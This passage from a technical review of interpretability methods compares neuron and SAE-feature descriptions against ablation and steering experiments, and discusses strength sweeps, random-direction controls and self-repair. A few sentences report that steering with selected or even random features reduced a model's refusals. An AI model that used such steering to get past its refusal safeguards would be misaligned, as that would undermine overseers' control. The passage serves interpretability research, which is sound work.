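| Linear explanations, concepts from image labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanations, concepts from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

It would be easy to read the last column as evidence of a separate causal failure, on top of the modest correlations. But most of the drop is arithmetic. Suppose that an error in the activation changes the loss in proportion to its size, and that the errors vary in much the same way as the activations do. If the predictions are well scaled and have a correlation of $\rho$ with the real activations, their typical error is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the error of the constant average, so

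$$\alpha \approx 1 - \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

By this formula, a correlation of 0.38 gives an ablation score of about 0.07, and 0.29 gives about 0.04, very close to the measured values. The three older methods did slightly better than the formula predicts. An ablation score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87. Oikarinen and Weng likewise found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores.

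In these experiments, the replacement test mostly confirmed, using a stricter measure, that the descriptions left much of the activity unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng consider three possible reasons: poor descriptions, a poor simulator, and neurons that have no simple description. They suspect that the third accounts for a large part of the unexplained activity.

### Better descriptions in a current model

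Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire are more optimistic. In their November 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open-weight language model from China, AI agents that could run experiments wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions were also used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

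For the replacement test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations simulated from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. That percentage is not directly comparable with the ablation scores of Oikarinen and Weng, who tested on all images and divided by the total damage.

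They also traced how each neuron interacts with earlier and later ones, and found that most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. This part of the study includes random-direction baselines. The experiments on BERT showed why such controls are important.

These results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues. The models are very different, and so are the explainers, since GPT-4 could not test its descriptions. The questions also differ: Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons with a given description carry a concept from the input to the answer in a particular task, while Tigges and colleagues tested whether a description predicts a neuron's activity well enough to replace it. The predicted activity may be a good replacement for one neuron's activity and still have little influence on a task that depends on hundreds of neurons.

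The 95% also needs some caution, because random text is an easy comparison. For the imaginary unit that is active on *court*, the wrong description *legal text* fits 90% of the active passages and correctly excludes 99% of the inactive ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, it would be right 94% of the time.

A description doesn't necessarily name a neuron's effect, even if replacing the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions repairs the damage caused by removing that activity. The simulator predicts only how active the neuron is. The network's own outgoing weights then turn the predicted activity into an effect, whether or not anyone knows what the effect is.

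The promoting version of the *court* unit makes this concrete. It raises the probability of *house* and *yard*. With *legal text* as the description, the predicted activation is wrong by 1 on 20 of the 1,000 passages. A constant average of 0.1 is wrong by 0.9 on the 100 active passages and by 0.1 on the other 900, which adds up to 180. If the output changes in proportion to the error, the ablation score is

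$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{20}{180} \approx 0.89$$

A description that is wrong about the trigger and does not mention *house* or *yard* would therefore repair almost nine tenths of the damage. The score would be the same if the unit promoted *racket* and *umpire* instead.

Unlike a plain correlation, the replacement test gives more weight to errors that change the output, so a description loses little for failing to predict activations that barely affect the output. For the idle unit, whose outgoing weights are zero, the score is undefined because both sums in the formula are zero. The test can thus show that a neuron affects the output and that a description tracks the activity responsible.

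To test a claim about a neuron's effect, a researcher has to predict how the output will change. The vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream is one source of such predictions. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by these vectors, and those neurons steered the behaviour of open-weight models about as well as methods that require training. Because the vectors helped select the neurons, this success cannot be credited only to the descriptions of what activates them.

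### How much the weak activations matter

Descriptions usually fit a neuron's strongest activations best. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the weaker activations contribute to the network's behaviour, and the studies seem to disagree on this.

Oikarinen and Weng removed each neuron in ResNet-50 in turn and worked out which images accounted for the change in the network's results. The 15 images that MILAN uses, out of 50,000, accounted for 0.26% of the total change. The 10% of images that activated the neuron most strongly accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Each of the top 15 images had about nine times the effect of an average image, but there were too few strongly activating images to explain most of the change. The effect was more concentrated in these images in later layers, where the top 10% accounted for 39%.

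Tigges and colleagues found instead that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations on every pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this result comes from a single model with an unusual structure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, but did not touch another expert that is always on. In 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured what share of neurons had to stay for the loss to rise by the same 2.9%.

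| Study | Model | Which activations count as strong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng | ResNet-50 | A neuron's top 10% of images | 31% of the neuron's effect |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | The top 7.8% of neurons on each token | Loss rises by 2.9% if only these remain |
| inneratom-ai | Smallest Gemma 3 | The top 37.9% of neurons on each token | Loss rises by 2.9% if only these remain |
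| inneratom-ai | Largest Gemma 3 | The top 21.5% of neurons on each token | Loss rises by 2.9% if only these remain |

In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, but the number needed rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. Weaker activations therefore seem to matter more in ordinary models than the result for Qwen suggests.

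Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Oikarinen and Weng added up the size of every change, whether it helped or hurt. If weak activations make the network slightly better on one image and slightly worse on the next, both changes increase this total, but they cancel out in an average loss. Weak activations can therefore produce much of the change in a network's outputs while contributing little to its overall performance. The studies also ranked different things. Oikarinen and Weng ranked the images for one neuron, whereas the language-model studies ranked the neurons on one token.

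A description of the strong activations may explain nearly all of what keeps a large model's average loss low, but relying on it for a rare kind of text is riskier. A 2.9% rise in average loss could be spread evenly or fall mostly on a few subjects, just as removing the bed neuron from AlexNet barely affected its overall accuracy but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points.

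## Steering tests on SAE features: what activates a feature and what it produces

Researchers can steer a model with an SAE feature to test whether the feature's effect matches a description written from the text that activates it.

### Early results on Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024 Anthropic found that its model Claude 3 Sonnet would talk about the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers turned up a feature that was active on mentions of the bridge. A few months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) more systematically tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers varied the steering factor between −20 and 20 and measured the model's biases and general abilities.

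Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's abilities, but beyond that range its accuracy on knowledge questions fell sharply. Within the range, many features had the effect their descriptions suggest. Moving the feature *pro-life and anti-abortion stance* from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for neutrality and another for multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test.

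Steering also had effects that the descriptions gave no reason to expect. Turning up the pro-life feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although the feature did not appear to be active on text about immigration. A feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. Turning up *gender bias awareness* raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The description did not indicate the direction of the effect, since awareness of bias might just as well make a model less biased.

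Anthropic concluded that there is "no inherent reason" why the contexts that activate a feature should correspond to its effect. But the study covered only 29 features out of millions, and the researchers steered the model both while it read each question and while it answered. In a preliminary comparison, ordinary prompts had side effects similar to those of steering. Some of the unexpected effects may therefore come from links between political opinions within the model rather than from faulty descriptions.

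### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of test on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini as the explainer. They steered about 18 features and checked the activations of more than 150 whose descriptions mention coffee.

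For several features, both the triggers and the effects fitted the description. A layer 18 feature described as *mentions of coffee and related terms* was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given the words "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model named a margarita, but with the feature turned up it named coffee. Features for regret and for phrases such as *would have* also fitted their descriptions in both respects.

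Others did not fit:

| Description | What activated the feature | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| *references to coffee* | The letters *coff*, including in *coffin* | Turned down, it changed *coffin* to *casket* in a sentence about a funeral |
| *the word "Morocco" and its variations* | Words with *mor*, such as *morsel* and *morals* | Turned up, it produced *Morocco* after one prompt and *morning* after another |
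| *exposure to hazards or influential experiences* | The word *exposure*, including in photography | Turned down, it removed *exposure* from a text about cameras |

In all three cases, the effect of steering matched what actually activated the feature. The descriptions were wrong about what activated it, and therefore about the effect. Running the model on the word *coffin* would have shown the first error without any steering.

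Two other cases look more like a real difference between what activates a feature and what it produces. Steering with a feature for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" was active on the words *Racing Pigeon*, but when the model had to name a bird, steering with the feature changed its answer from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. This is weak evidence, because Ronge and colleagues compared single continuations with a fixed random seed. The tennis result may also reflect steering strength rather than such a difference. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that strength can change the kind of text a feature produces.

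The descriptions also did not distinguish features well. Layer 18 has five features with descriptions about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues picked the ten terms that best fitted its description, such as *latte art* for the feature about cafés and coffee culture. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more than the other four. Another feature, with a description about climate change, was active on over 96% of all tokens.

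Ronge and colleagues chose their examples because they think even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety. The examples show what kinds of failure occur but cannot show how common they are.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a steering test that can run automatically on many features. The idea is that if a description fits a feature's effect, it should be easier to guess from text the model writes under steering than from its ordinary text. For a description $z$, the intervention score is

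$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation written with the feature turned up, and $g$ is a continuation written without steering. A separate scoring model reads each continuation, and $p(z \mid i)$ is the probability it assigns to the description $z$ after reading $i$. For example, if steering raises the probability of the description *reputation* from 0.001 to 0.01, the score for that prompt is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

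The scores are comparable only if the interventions are equally strong. A large enough push can make a model repeat one word whatever the prompt, and that effect is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore measured the strength of each intervention as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much steering changes the model's probabilities for the next token. For each feature, the push was adjusted until $\sigma$ was within about 10% of a fixed target.

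The test used 40 prompts per feature, each cut off at the first token on which the feature was active. For ten of the prompts, the explainer received a list of the next tokens that steering had made more likely, and wrote a description from those. The other 30 prompts were used for scoring, with continuations of up to eight tokens. The descriptions were therefore based on the features' effects rather than on their top-activating examples.

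Paulo and colleagues scored two controls in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B: features from an SAE with random weights, and real features with their descriptions shuffled. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than either control. Pushing in a random direction had no easily described effect, even in late layers. These results rule out that any push of the same strength would score equally well. However, the random-SAE control is fairly easy to pass, since even fuzzing separates real features from those of a random SAE, which have a median fuzzing score of only 0.55.

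Testing a feature's effects can be useful when what activates it is hard to describe. Turning up one feature in layer 32 makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the feature's ordinary description scored only 0.6 on detection, where chance is about 0.5. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, so an explainer describing its trigger would have to work out everything the model uses to anticipate such a word. Describing the effect only requires noticing which words become more likely.

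Across the features in this layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores are for different descriptions of the same feature. The fuzzing score is for a description written from activating text, and the intervention score is for one written from the feature's effects. The correlation therefore means that features whose triggers are harder to describe have, on average, effects that are slightly easier to describe. The experiment did not test how well a description of the trigger predicts the effect. There was little correlation in early layers, where all intervention scores were low, or in the last layer.

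### The logit lens and two scores for each feature

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov compared what activates a feature with what it produces, without using written descriptions. They represented each feature by a list of words from the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

In the last step of a language model, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. For a feature with decoder direction $d$, the scores are

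$$W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d)$$

where LN is the normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix. The 20 tokens with the highest scores form the feature's list $\ell$.

The input score measures whether these are also the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature was strongly active and collected the most activating token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens,

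$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether turning up the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and steered the feature with a large factor of 10. They then computed

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

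Here $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any plausible next word. The output score is then roughly the increase in that token's probability.

Arad and colleagues picked 100 features at random from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and Gemma 2 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both.

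A feature in layer 8 of the smaller model has *primary* at the top of its list. It activates on that word, with an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 has *hair* at the top of its list, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Under moderate steering of this feature, the model continued "She saw" with text about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

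Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did often promoted a word that follows the activating word. For instance, a feature in layer 18 activates on *contact*, and steering it made the model write *lenses* repeatedly. *Lenses* is also on the feature's list, but below *contact*.

### Features that matter without promoting their own words

A feature with a low output score can still affect the model's output. When Arad and colleagues steered very strongly with the *primary* feature, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been *primary*. They count this as a failure to steer, because *school* was not the intended word. But one would expect this of a mediator, since the feature carries the information that the last word was *primary*, and later layers use this to predict the next word. The description *the word "primary"* correctly identifies what activates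 the feature, and a reader who takes it to mean that the last word was *primary* could predict the effect.

The output score misses such cases because the logit lens leaves out the later layers, and it leaves out the most layers for early features. The features that Liu and Deng found to direct attention would also score low unless they happened to promote their listed words.

Features for intermediate steps have the same problem. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's earlier work, in which features for California and Los Angeles were active when Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. If the model used the California feature to reach the answer, the feature helped produce *Sacramento* without making the word *California* more likely in the output. But Ronge and colleagues point out that the feature's activity alone does not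 show that the model used it.

Arad and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens often gives unreadable results in early layers, but reply that many early features have coherent token lists, even in the first two layers, where the lists match the words that activate the features. This makes the input scores more credible, but not the output scores. A direction in layer 1 may resemble the current input word because the model is still storing that word, in which case the list reflects the input rather than the model's upcoming output.

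A score from one neutral prompt can also misrepresent a feature whose effect varies between inputs. Hoang cites earlier findings that on some inputs, steering can push the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. This happens more with some features than others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active together with others, help predict how consistent its effect is and how much it disturbs other features.

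Gradients avoid the logit lens's main weakness, because they follow a small change through all the later layers. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the model's internal activity, $\Delta$ is the change the researcher makes to it, and $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the chosen output. In their four models, this closely matched the real effect of small steering steps. For the features with the largest coefficients, a regression of the output on recorded activations typically overestimated the effect of steering more than a hundredfold. Picking the largest coefficients exaggerates the error, but these are the features that a researcher who relied on correlation would choose.

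### AxBench: steering towards a written description

Neither of Arad and colleagues' scores uses written descriptions, but Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used them in their benchmark, *AxBench*. They took 500 machine-written descriptions of SAE features from the website Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and tried to make the model write about what each description names.

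The model answered ordinary instructions under steering. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero, so a method gets no credit for turning every answer into a list of coffee words. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, then scored the answers to the other half.

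They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe for the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |
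| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAE features were poor at steering the model towards the concepts in their descriptions. Many descriptions were also inaccurate about what activates the features, as the detection score of 0.695 shows, and Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor steering to this. They note that automated descriptions tend to name particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

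But wrong triggers cannot be the whole explanation. For the last row, the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose the feature that best detected each concept in a set of examples. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of averages, yet its steering score was less than half as high.

The detection scores may somewhat overstate how well the features detect concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contain the concept, while Gemma wrote most of those that don't, so a feature could score well by responding to GPT-4o-mini's style rather than to the concept. Counting words alone gave a detection score of 0.914.

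Arad and colleagues argue that the main problem was the choice of features. They repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their results with those of Wu and colleagues, including LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights for each concept:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
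| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench scores. Their filtered score was 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered run in layer 20, and 1.2 times in layer 31. The rest of the gain came from differences in the set-up, including a different judge model and possibly different instructions. The filtered score also excludes concepts whose features failed the filter, whereas the LoRA and prompting scores are averages over all the concepts.

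A separate test measured how many words from a feature's list appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. Features with an output score of at least 0.9 produced 1.1 to 1.4 such words on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. Removing features at random did not produce this improvement. Some of the improvement is expected because the filter and the measure of success use the same list. AxBench is the better test because its judge is given the feature's description but not its word list.

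The strongest opposing evidence comes from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B with tags, such as *baseball*, that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature got a tag if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches and also required a minimum output score.

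On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA. The judge rated them nearly as high as prompting for including the concept. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the success came from labels that rest on correlation, which Jørgensen and Hansen call surprising.

The result is less surprising for broad topics. A text about baseball usually continues to be about baseball, so a feature that helps the model predict the text's next words will often promote baseball words. The same short description then fits both what activates the feature and what it produces. It would not fit both for a feature that is active on *contact* and promotes *lenses*.

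The selection was also strict. It kept 50 matches per forum and layer from an SAE with 131,000 features, and it included only tags with at least 50 posts. Jørgensen and Hansen chose some of their settings based on steering results, so the method was not purely correlational. But they did this only for seven forums in one layer, and steering improved in the other layer too.

### How common the mismatch is

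Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 features at random, the largest such sample in these studies. For most of them, the words that activate the feature are not the words it promotes. But this mismatch does not always make a description misleading. The *primary* feature counts as a mismatch in this sample, even though a reader could predict its effect well from its description. Features that score low on both measures, as many do in the middle layers, may have effects that a list of 20 words cannot capture.

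AxBench covers 2,000 written descriptions, but its average scores don't show how many of them are wrong about what the feature produces. A feature can score zero because the description misstates what activates it, because it produces something other than what activates it, or because steering made the model's output ungrammatical. The judge can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that fully matched the concept but still received zero points for including it.

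Paulo and colleagues, Arad and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all ran their systematic steering tests on Gemma 2, a family of models from 2024. Guo and colleagues also found a large gap between correlation and effect in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, so the problem is not limited to Gemma. But they tested statistical scores rather than written descriptions. None of these studies measured how often a description of what triggers a feature is wrong about the feature's effect in a current model.

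## How an intervention can mislead: strength, duplicated units and damage from any large change

A single steering or ablation run tests one strength and leaves every other unit unchanged, so it can support a wrong description or count against a right one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen designed their *steering grid* to expose both errors. Each row is something a researcher can change: one feature, several features together, or a random direction of matching size. Each column is a strength, and the usual test of a description fills in only one cell.

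To steer, they added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at every token:

$$h' = h + c\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1 and $c$ is the strength. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. Its residual stream vectors at the steered layer had an average length of about 1,577, and $c$ usually ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so the largest pushes in that range were about 63% as long as the average vector.

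### One feature at five strengths

One Qwen feature was described as *AI self-disclaimer* because the text that activated it typically opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about its nature, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged as loops or fragments | Variety of words (normal = 1) |
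|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 |
| 500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

Disclaimers nearly vanished at −1,000, so someone who tried only that strength would accept the description. But turning the disclaimer feature up to 500 also removed most disclaimers, so someone who tried only 500 would reject it. At 500 the model adopted a contemplative voice, with sentences such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection", and at 1,000 it repeated such phrases in a loop.

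Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the description fits the feature only in its ordinary range. But the description may have been wrong even there. When they gave Claude four of the feature's top examples in two separate runs, it described introspective reflection both times and never mentioned disclaimers. A contemplative voice is roughly what one would expect from turning up an introspection feature. Either way, the sweep exposed a problem that a single run at −1,000 would have hidden.

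A feature in Gemma 2 2B, described in terms of disclaimers and comparisons with humans, gives a cleaner result. Turning it down to −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the description. But the share written in a collective "we" voice also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which the description gives no reason to expect. The text stayed as varied as usual. Most answers still had a disclaimer, so the new voice often appeared alongside the disclaimers instead of replacing them.

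Experimenters can control for strength by steering a feature at a range of positive and negative strengths and checking the quality of the text at each one. No single strength suits all features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested 100 features related to refusal in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The threshold for a change in behaviour was reached by 23 features at a strength of 2, another 39 at 3, and 25 more at 5. A test at strength 3 would therefore have missed 26 of the 88 features that eventually passed. The other 12 never reached the threshold in the tested range, but steering them at −20 still made refusals much rarer.

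Researchers can also set the strength by a rule before the main test. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) chose the smallest strength that moved a separate sentiment classifier's probability by at least 0.02 on average and left no more than a quarter of the examples with a probability close to 0 or 1. They then scaled the push to each feature's usual activation. Anthropic's usable range for Claude 3 Sonnet was an earlier limit of this kind.

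Ablations vary in strength, even though the experimenter doesn't set it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) prefers ablation because "it has no strength to tune", but setting an activation of 40 to zero is a change ten times as large as setting an activation of 4 to zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats replacement with zero or with an average as a dose that varies from input to input and can take the activity outside its natural range.

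### Checking that the text still makes sense

The detector behind the third column of the table flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. It does not flag text for repeating whole phrases. At a strength of 500 it flagged nothing, yet only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, compared with 89 without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen counted an answer as intact if it repeated no sequence of five words and its number of different words was at least 60% of its total word count.

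Broken text can look like a causal effect. For a Qwen feature described as relating to metaphysical questions, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 51.4% of completions at a strength of 500 and in 1.4% at 1,000. But 88.9% of the completions at 1,000 were word loops or garbled tokens, so the drop does not show that a strong push suppressed the topic. For another feature, described as relating to humans creating art, the corresponding share rose from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at 500 and stayed above 90% at 1,000. A single run in either direction would have led to much the same conclusion about this second feature as the whole sweep.

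Another possible check is how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, measured by the average negative log probability of its tokens:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This measure was closer to normal for the broken answers than for the interesting ones. It was 6.8 times its normal value for the disclaimer feature at 500, but only 1.3 times for a feature that made the model write disclaimers as single words separated by commas. Repetition is easier to predict than a new style, so a filter that rejects surprising text will tend to keep the broken answers and discard the interesting ones.

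Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 Qwen features with 12,000 completions to find out how common such changes of voice are. The rule they had set in advance picked out one feature, the one that produced words between commas, so the screen added no clear example.

That is poor evidence that the problem is rare. In Qwen, the intervention strengths that change the style also tend to break the text. The rule also could not detect even the original disclaimer case, because it required the feature's typical words to become less common, and in that case they became more common. The study does not estimate how often the problem occurs. Its models are small (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and nobody has checked the thresholds for intact text against human ratings.

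### Features that matter only together

Switching off the imaginary unit in the *court* example had no effect because a duplicate did the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a related pattern for three Qwen features, described as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. When any one of them was suppressed at −500, the model could still handle unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup or explaining how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three at −500 often ruined the responses. One recipe kept its layout but began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed meaningless codes among its ingredients.

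However, three pushes add up to a larger one. The cosine similarities between the three directions are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the combined direction has length

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At a strength of −500, the joint push therefore has a length of about 955, so it is fairer to compare it with one feature at −1,000. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −1,000 produced placeholder codes in 1 of 90 completions, compared with 7 of 72 when all three features were suppressed at −500. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

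To test whether suppressing any three features would have the same effect, the researchers suppressed five other sets of three, matched for combined length. None of the 360 completions contained placeholder codes, but 8% to 54% of each set's completions were loops or fragments, compared with only 4% for the original three. Suppressing three features at this strength damages the text in most cases, but suppressing the original three causes a different kind of damage. The placeholder detector also looks for "Vc." followed by a number, a quirk of the completions from the original three, so it might miss equally empty text from another set.

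### Random directions of the same size

Steering with random directions tests whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with 50 random directions. Steering with the single feature, the three features or the random directions increased the norm of the residual stream by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the original.

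| Model, direction of steering and type of damage | One feature | Three features | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, down: placeholder codes | 1 of 90 | 7 of 72 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Gemma, up: loops or fragments in unrelated tasks | Not tested at this size | 21 of 36 | 2 of 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, down: loops or fragments in unrelated tasks | 3 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 0 of 120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, up: loops or fragments in unrelated tasks | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 3 of 120 |

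The size of the push alone cannot explain the results for Qwen, Gemma or the first Llama test. In Qwen, only one of the six cases from random directions resembled a real placeholder, and the others were loops or ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)". However, the Qwen completions came from only six prompts, and four of the seven cases from pushing the three features together came from a soup recipe prompt. On that prompt, pushing the three features together produced 4 cases in 12 completions, compared with 2 in 400 for random directions.

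The evidence that the three features have a special joint role is weaker. In Gemma, one feature at a strength of 400, slightly more than the joint push of 345, damaged 38.9% of unrelated completions. In Llama, turning down one feature reduced the variety of words about as much as turning down three (to 0.27 and 0.30 of normal). When the researchers turned the features up, variety fell to 0.42 with three features and 0.79 with one, so the combination did matter in that case, although the loop detector did not register the effect.

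Pushing a model in a random direction can also damage its output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) by Korznikov and others for this, and found the same in their own data. In Qwen, random pushes reduced the variety of words to 0.65 of normal, the same as pushing the single feature, and 8.5% of the completions were loops or fragments. They therefore compare the kinds of damage that random pushes and the feature cause.

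In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a randomly chosen feature nearly eliminated refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. So if a description predicted that steering would reduce refusals, even a random feature could appear to confirm it. Steering with the feature selected for refusal gave the highest refusal rates on harmful requests. This is much better evidence, because the random feature had the opposite effect.

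*Angular Steering* (2025) found that steering in random planes had little or no effect in five of six models. But this method rotates only the part of the activity that lies in the chosen plane. In 3,000 dimensions, a random plane typically contains about 2.6% of a vector's length, so rotating that part should have little effect. A random control is informative only if it disturbs the model as much as the real intervention does.

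Some models also have a few extremely large activations, and ablating a feature might have an effect only because it disturbs these. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by splitting each feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which the activity varies most and a part perpendicular to it. For the 50 most influential features in each of nine models, removing only the perpendicular part had 71% to 107% of the effect of removing the whole contribution, so most of the effect did not come from the dominant direction.

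### When other parts of the model compensate

Ablating one part of a model can change what later parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and might encourage a model to learn backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, across several model families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

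They identified two mechanisms. The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. If removing a head reduces that size from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by 11%. The second involves a small number of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier layers wrote, and erase less when those layers write less.

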